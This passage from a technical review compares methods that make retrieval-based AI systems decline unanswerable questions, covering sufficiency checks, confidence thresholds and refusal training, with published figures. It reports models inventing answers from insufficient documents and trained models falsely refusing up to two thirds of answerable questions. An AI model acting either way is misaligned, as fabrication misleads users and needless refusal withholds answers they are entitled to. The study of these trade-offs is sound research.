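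Differences in what counts as unanswerable explain some of this. Thakur and colleagues chose facts that the models were unlikely to know. Miao and colleagues count an answer as a failure even if it is true and the model filled a gap in the documents from memory, and they report no run without documents to show how often that happened. If the larger models knew many of the answers, their rejection rates would suggest that they made things up more often than they did.

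The rules for recognising a refusal explain less of the difference, since neither study counts a reply as a refusal if it goes on to guess. The tasks differ far more. Setiawan's models read short passages and chose between two permitted decisions, while those in EnterpriseRAG worked in Chinese with long document sets and had to meet a list of other requirements. Miao and colleagues also found only 12 of their 227 gaps in real logs and constructed the rest. They checked that their artificial contradictions were about as hard as natural ones but report no such check for the gaps.

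DeclineCraft and EnterpriseRAG both show that a strong model can still be bad at declining. Setiawan cites a similar finding by Joren and colleagues, that strong models often invent an answer when the context is insufficient. In EnterpriseRAG, even the best model declined no more than half of the cases it should have. In DeclineCraft, the Qwen3.5 models were among the most accurate but failed to admit ignorance on most of the unanswerable questions. They more often denied that the item existed than made up an answer. To know how often a system will decline, an operator has to measure it with the documents, search settings and instructions its users will get.

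## Methods that make a system decline

Besides rewording a system's instructions, an operator can raise its negative rejection rate in four ways. The operator can add a scope check before the search, a sufficiency check on the retrieved documents, or a confidence threshold on the finished answer. The operator can also train the model, which affects everything it writes.

### A scope check before retrieval

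A scope check uses only the question. A classifier, usually a language model given a description of the service's subject, determines whether the question belongs to that subject. The system refuses off-topic questions at once and begins a search for the rest. FARSIQA rejects the question about Japan's flag in this way.

A scope check uses a classifier to reject questions that are off the subject. It can't catch a question on the right subject whose answer is missing, because the classifier has no access to the collection. If ten of every 100 unanswerable questions that users ask are off the subject, a perfect scope check adds at most ten percentage points to the negative rejection rate.

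A scope check can also turn away good questions. Suppose 950 of 1,000 questions are on the subject and the classifier wrongly rejects 2% of them. The system then turns away 19 good questions in order to refuse at most 50 irrelevant ones, many of which the model might have declined anyway. A lenient check therefore makes sense if a later step looks for missing evidence. Published tests that add a scope check to an otherwise unchanged system are hard to find, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

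### A sufficiency check after retrieval

A sufficiency check takes the question and the retrieved documents and labels the documents sufficient or insufficient. If they are insufficient, the system can refuse or search again. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines documents as sufficient if there is some plausible answer to the question given the information in them. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because Paris could be in France or Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

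The definition doesn't depend on a reference answer, so a live system can apply it. But it also doesn't require the documents to be right, so a sufficiency check guards against missing evidence but does little against false evidence. For example, the altered passage in Setiawan's test, which named Anne Archer as the singer, would count as sufficient.

Joren and colleagues produced the label by having Gemini 1.5 Pro list the smaller questions on which the answer depends, answer each one, and then choose the label. They tested this method on 115 hand-labeled pairs of questions and documents, which they made hard by including closely related information that did not answer the question. Gemini matched the human label 93.0% of the time with one worked example in its prompt and 87.0% without it. FLAMe, a smaller model built for grading, did so 87.8% of the time. Searching the documents for the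 reference answer's words matched the human label 80.9% of the time, but this method requires the answer in advance.

The important error for declining is judging documents sufficient when they lack the answer. The published precision and recall imply that Gemini made this error on about 8% of the insufficient document sets and FLAMe on about 19%. FARSIQA's check made it on roughly 30% to 40%, though on different questions.

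Joren and colleagues also ran five models on the hand-labeled questions. The first three columns show, in percent, how the models responded to the 52 insufficient sets of documents. The last column shows how often they declined when the documents were sufficient.

| Model | Declined | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Declined, documents sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.0 | 9.6 | 40.4 | 1.6 |
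| GPT-4o | 61.5 | 23.1 | 15.4 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.8 | 9.6 | 36.5 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 73.1 | 7.7 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 55.8 | 9.6 | 34.6 | 3.2 |

When the documents were insufficient, these models, all from 2024, still answered between 27% and 50% of the time. According to the paper's abstract, strong models often give wrong answers instead of abstaining, but on the hand-labeled cases every model declined more often than it answered wrongly. On three larger datasets, with labels from Gemini, the researchers found that models tended to invent answers more often than they declined, especially when a question required several facts. The hand labels are more reliable, but they cover only 52 cases, so a measured 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 64%.

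They also found that two models abstained less often when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions fell from 84.1% to 52% of questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. These figures apparently come from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, and 77.4% of its questions came with sufficient documents. Models ought to stop abstaining on most of those questions once they can read the answer. This is compatible with DeclineCraft's finding that documents made models decline more, because DeclineCraft's rate covers only questions that the documents can't answer.

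Joren and colleagues advise against refusing whenever the label is "insufficient", because models often answer these questions correctly. On MuSiQue, 55.4% of the questions had insufficient documents, and GPT-4o still answered 61.4% of those correctly. Refusing them all would lose about 34 correct answers per 100 questions. Some of those answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, and in others the model supplied a missing step from memory.

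This is a loss only if the user doesn't need a source for the answer. The strict policy suits a lawyer who needs an authority to cite, but it withholds much of what the model knows from someone who only wants the answer.

### A confidence threshold on the answer

A system with a confidence threshold produces an answer and an estimate of how likely it is to be right. It shows the answer if the estimate exceeds the threshold and otherwise refuses. The operator can set the threshold according to how harmful a wrong answer would be. This method catches unanswerable questions when the model is unsure, but not when it is confidently wrong, as it may well be when a page on the Magma Cube appears to answer a question about the Sulfur Cube. It also lets through confident answers from the model's memory, whatever the documents contain.

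Joren and colleagues obtained the number in two ways. For open models, they sampled 20 answers to each question and asked the model repeatedly whether they were correct. For proprietary models, where so many calls would be expensive, they asked for the two most likely answers with a probability for each. They then combined this confidence with the sufficiency label in a logistic regression, which can be written as

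*estimated chance of being right = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × confidence + w × s))*

where *s* is 1 if the documents suffice and 0 if they don't. The regression learns *a*, *b* and *w* from questions whose answers someone has already marked right or wrong. With invented values of *a* = −2, *b* = 3 and *w* = 1.5, the estimates are:

| Model's confidence | Documents sufficient | Documents insufficient |
|---|---|---|
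| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.38 |

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, the threshold is 0.5 and the system declines only in the last case. If the penalty is three times the reward, the threshold is 0.75 and the system answers only when the model is confident and the documents suffice. Insufficient documents therefore make the system require more confidence before it answers, but do not by themselves force it to decline.

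Adding the label raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2 to 10% over confidence alone, depending on the model and the dataset. The gain exceeded 10% for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA when the system answered only its safest questions, and 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of all questions. Gemma showed no gain on MuSiQue, where the label's weight in the regression was zero. It answered only 18.4% of that dataset correctly, so its confidence was probably enough to predict most of its failures.

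These results on retrieved documents measure correct answers, not refusals of unanswerable questions, so they can't be used to calculate a negative rejection rate. The sufficiency label was also weaker than it could have been because, to save computation, the researchers used FLAMe, which processed the documents in chunks of 1,600 tokens and labeled them sufficient if any single chunk was. This rule can miss sufficient evidence when a question needs facts from different chunks.

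An operator can finely adjust the confidence threshold below which a system declines only if the system reports many different confidence values. Arora and colleagues trained two small models to state a confidence with each answer to a mathematics problem, as a baseline for their own method. One model ended up using only three values on its training problems, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, which leaves an operator almost no choice of threshold.

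### Training on examples of refusal

Developers can also train the model itself to decline. The model still receives the question and documents, and it outputs either an answer or a refusal without a separate check. It can learn to recognise the kinds of gap that appear in its training examples, but it may not recognise other kinds.

The simplest way to train a model to decline is to replace some answers in its training data with "I don't know". Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions with their retrieved documents, and made this replacement for 400 questions whose documents were insufficient. On MuSiQue, the share of all questions the model declined fell from 11.8% before training to 2.2% afterwards, while its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. A version trained only on real answers never declined, so the 400 examples had some effect, but a weaker one than the 1,600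 examples with answers. The researchers also kept whichever saved version of the model gave the most correct answers, which favours models that seldom decline.

Song and colleagues had more success with Trust-Align, a set of about 19,000 training items, each consisting of a question, its documents, a preferred reply and a worse one. They started from roughly 10,000 questions in the training parts of ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5 (a set of questions that need long explanations). For each question they retrieved 100 documents and picked five that covered the reference answer as fully as all 100 did. They then mixed good and irrelevant documents in different combinations to make about 70,000 cases. For the unanswerable cases, they chose documents that resembled the good ones but didn't support the answer.

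The preferred reply to an answerable question was a text in which GPT-4 joined the supported claims with their citations, and the preferred reply to an unanswerable one was a standard refusal. To get realistic bad replies, Song and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the source datasets and ran it on all the cases. About 41,000 of its replies contained errors, including 13,067 answers to unanswerable questions and 8,786 refusals of answerable ones. They ranked the faulty replies by severity and kept the worse half.

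Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies to the same question, making the preferred reply more probable relative to the worse one. For an unanswerable question, the preferred reply is a refusal and the worse one is an invented answer. Training can also include answerable questions where an answer is preferred to a refusal, which should reduce needless refusals.

The refusal score improved over the baselines in all 27 combinations of model and test set. That score combines both kinds of refusal, but each rate can be calculated from the score and the published share of questions answered. The table gives these rates for Llama 3 8B, in percent, and compares Trust-Align with FRONT, an earlier method that trains models to cite their sources. The last two columns show the published correctness scores. ExpertQA was not in the training data.

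| Test set | Negative rejection, FRONT | Negative rejection, Trust-Align | False refusal, FRONT | False refusal, Trust-Align | Correctness, FRONT | Correctness, Trust-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 2 | 65 | 0 | 32 | 62.25 | 53.94 |
| QAMPARI | 0 | 89 | 0 | 50 | 13.53 | 35.35 |
| ELI5 | 1 | 90 | 0 | 65 | 18.99 | 20.81 |
| ExpertQA | 1 | 93 | 0 | 62 | 30.34 | 27.36 |

The model learned to decline, and it also did so on a new set of questions with retrieved documents. But it also refused between a third and two thirds of the questions it could have answered. The correctness score only partly reflects these refusals because it also rewards declining unanswerable questions. On QAMPARI, where most questions are unanswerable, the score more than doubled even though the model declined half of the answerable ones.

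Some of these false refusals are excusable, because a question counts as answerable if even one claim is supported, and a model might reasonably decline when most of the answer is missing. The increase in false refusals also varies by model. On ASQA, Llama 3.2 3B had a negative rejection rate of 42% and a false refusal rate of 11% with Trust-Align, compared with 11% and 1% with FRONT.

Correctness was higher than the baselines' on QAMPARI for all nine models, on ELI5 for five and on ASQA for two. Song and colleagues attribute the weak ASQA results partly to the baselines' use of memory, which can inflate their scores, and partly to their own models' refusals of answerable questions. Llama 3 8B refused 32% of answerable questions, which must account for a good part of its shortfall on ASQA.

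The preference pairs may matter less for refusal than the unanswerable questions do. Both models that Song and colleagues tested answered every question when their training included no unanswerable ones. Llama 3 8B had almost the same refusal score on ASQA after ordinary fine-tuning (66.06) as after DPO (65.49). With ordinary fine-tuning, its negative rejection rate was 51% and its false refusal rate was 20%. DPO mainly made this model more cautious and improved its citations. Llama 3.2 3B, however, answered more questions after DPO than after ordinary fine-tuning.

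### Rewarding a model for declining

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The developer has to decide what score a refusal gets, but doesn't have to write the ideal reply.

*Abstain-R1*, from April 2026, applies this to a model with 3 billion parameters. The model first trained on 4,600 worked examples that included refusals, and then by reinforcement on mathematics problems, about 30% of which could not be solved from the information given. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

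| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation of what is missing | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", without it | −1 | 0.3 |

Let *u* be the probability that the question is unanswerable, *p* the model's chance of answering correctly if it isn't, and *e* the reward it can expect for a justified refusal, between 0.3 and 1. Answering earns (1 − *u*)*p* on average, and declining earns *ue* − (1 − *u*). Declining is therefore better when

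*u > (1 + p) ÷ (1 + p + e)*

With *p* = 0.5, declining has a higher expected reward than guessing only when the question is more than 60% likely to be unanswerable, or more than 83% if the model can't explain what is missing. Even a model with no chance of answering correctly should decline only when that likelihood is above 50%. On a problem that is solvable but too hard for the model, a refusal loses a point and a wrong answer loses nothing, so the model should always guess. The reward therefore trains the model to notice missing information, but not to admit that a problem is too hard for it.

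The results below, in percent, are for a test of about 2,900 questions from many subjects, without a retrieval step.

| Version | Correct, answerable | False refusals | Unanswerable questions declined | Declined with the right explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Original model, five examples in the prompt | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 | 44.4 |
| Worked examples only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
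| Full training, no penalty for false refusals | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Full training | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |

The rise from 9.4% to 68.1% overstates the benefit of training, because only "I don't know" in a set format counted as a refusal, and five examples in the prompt were enough to bring the untrained model to 59.2%. That model may already have been able to decline and lacked only the expected wording. Full training still gave a solid improvement over the prompted model, raising justified refusals by 9 points and accuracy by 7, and lowering false refusals by 3.

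Learning to decline lowered the model's accuracy on answerable questions by about 10 points, compared with the same model trained without unanswerable questions, which got 67.5% of them right. The researchers conclude that training preserved performance on answerable questions, but this is true only in comparison with the original model.

Transfer to two benchmarks the model had not seen was modest. On AbstainQA, which is multiple-choice, the share of unanswerable questions it declined rose from 30.0% to 40.1%, and false refusals rose from 15.3% to 16.8%. On SelfAware, refusals rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, but *Abstain-R1* gives no false refusal rate for that benchmark.

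GracefulRL, which Arora and colleagues published in October 2026, needs no labels for which questions are answerable. It uses the rewards already described: 1 for a success, *r* for a refusal and 0 for an error. A guess with a chance *p* of success has an average reward of *p*, so refusing is better when *p* is below *r*. At *r* = 0.4, a guess that succeeds 30% of the time has an average reward of 0.3, which is less than the 0.4 for refusing. At *r* = 0.8, the model should decline unless it is at least 80% likely to succeed.

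Ordinary training on this reward can collapse into constant refusal, as it did on the maze task, so Arora and colleagues train on a different quantity:

*(1 − r) × log(probability of success) + r × log(1 − probability of error)*

The logarithm of success falls without limit as success becomes rare, so the incentive to attempt problems remains. Using the logarithm also changes the best policy. Suppose a model succeeds with a fixed chance *p* whenever it attempts a given problem. Setting the derivative to zero shows that it should always attempt the problem if *p* is at least *r*, and otherwise attempt it with probability (1 − *r*) ÷ (1 − *p*). At *r* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.5, the simple reward favors no attempts, but the logarithmic version favors attempting the problem 40% of the time, and half of those attempts are wrong. The model therefore still guesses when *p* is below *r*, but its error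 rate on any one problem stays at or below 1 − *r*, here 20%.

One model learned five levels of caution at once, each tied to a sentence in the prompt, from "Be very optimistic and always attempt an answer" (*r* = 0) to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing" (*r* = 0.8). This is the model that made so few errors on AIME at its most careful setting. It also gave more correct answers, for the same number of errors, than the baseline that applies a threshold to stated confidence. In Minesweeper, with *r* = 0.5, success rose from 67.4% to 77.4% and errors fell from 17.0% to 6.0%.

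To test whether this caution carries over to other subjects, Arora and colleagues ran the mathematics model on *AbstentionBench*, whose questions come from fields such as history and medicine. Its average abstention F1 rose from 0.472 at *r* = 0.2 to 0.677 at *r* = 0.8, compared with 0.590 for an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size. This is encouraging because the training covered only mathematics. But F1 combines missed refusals with false ones, so it doesn't show how many answerable questions the model declined at *r* = 0.8.

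Neither of these reinforcement learning studies trained or tested a model with a search step. GracefulRL rewards any correct answer, including one from memory. To use it for a system that should answer only from its documents, a developer would have to count an answer as a success only if the documents supported it.

### Costs in correct answers, computation and delay

The table lists the methods. The figures for correct answers come from different models and questions, so they show the size of the problem but can't be used to rank the methods.

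| Method | Cost in correct answers | Extra computation per question | Delay for the user | Evidence from retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope check | Not measured separately | One short model call | Small, and a rejected question skips the search | Only as part of FARSIQA |
| Refusing on every "insufficient" label | About 34 per 100 questions for GPT-4o on MuSiQue | A second reading of the documents | One more step before the answer | Yes |
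| Confidence threshold | Depends on the threshold | From almost nothing to 25 calls or more | Small for a stated confidence, large for repeated sampling | Yes |
| Trust-Align | 32 to 65% of answerable questions refused by Llama 3 8B | None after training | None | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | About 10 points in *Abstain-R1*, 3 in competition mathematics | None after training | Time spent reasoning | No |

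Training moves the computation to the developer. The larger GracefulRL model took 1,000 training steps on 16 high-end graphics processors, with 1,024 replies in each step. After training, a refusal takes no more computation than an answer, but users still wait if the model reasons at length before declining. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore penalized reasoning that continues after the model has established whether information is missing. Their models' abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average, and their reasoning became 44% shorter. These results also come from questions without retrieval.

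An operator who rents a proprietary model usually can't train it this way, but can still use the three checks and the prompt. Changing the prompt is a sensible first step because it takes almost no effort, and in Mohammadi's pilot one added sentence removed nearly all the unsupported claims about missing material. Checks are also easier to adjust than a trained model. A law firm can raise its threshold for court filings and lower it for background reading, whereas a trained model's level of caution is fixed unless its developers built in settings to change it, as GracefulRL's did.

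Combining methods helps a system decline when it should, but it also increases false refusals. FLAMe identified about 81% of the insufficient document sets, and Gemma 2 27B alone declined on 56%. If their errors were independent, the pair would decline on about 92%, and their false refusal rate would be about 9%, up from Gemma's 3%. The real gain is probably smaller, because both are likely to make errors on the same passages, those that closely resemble an answer.
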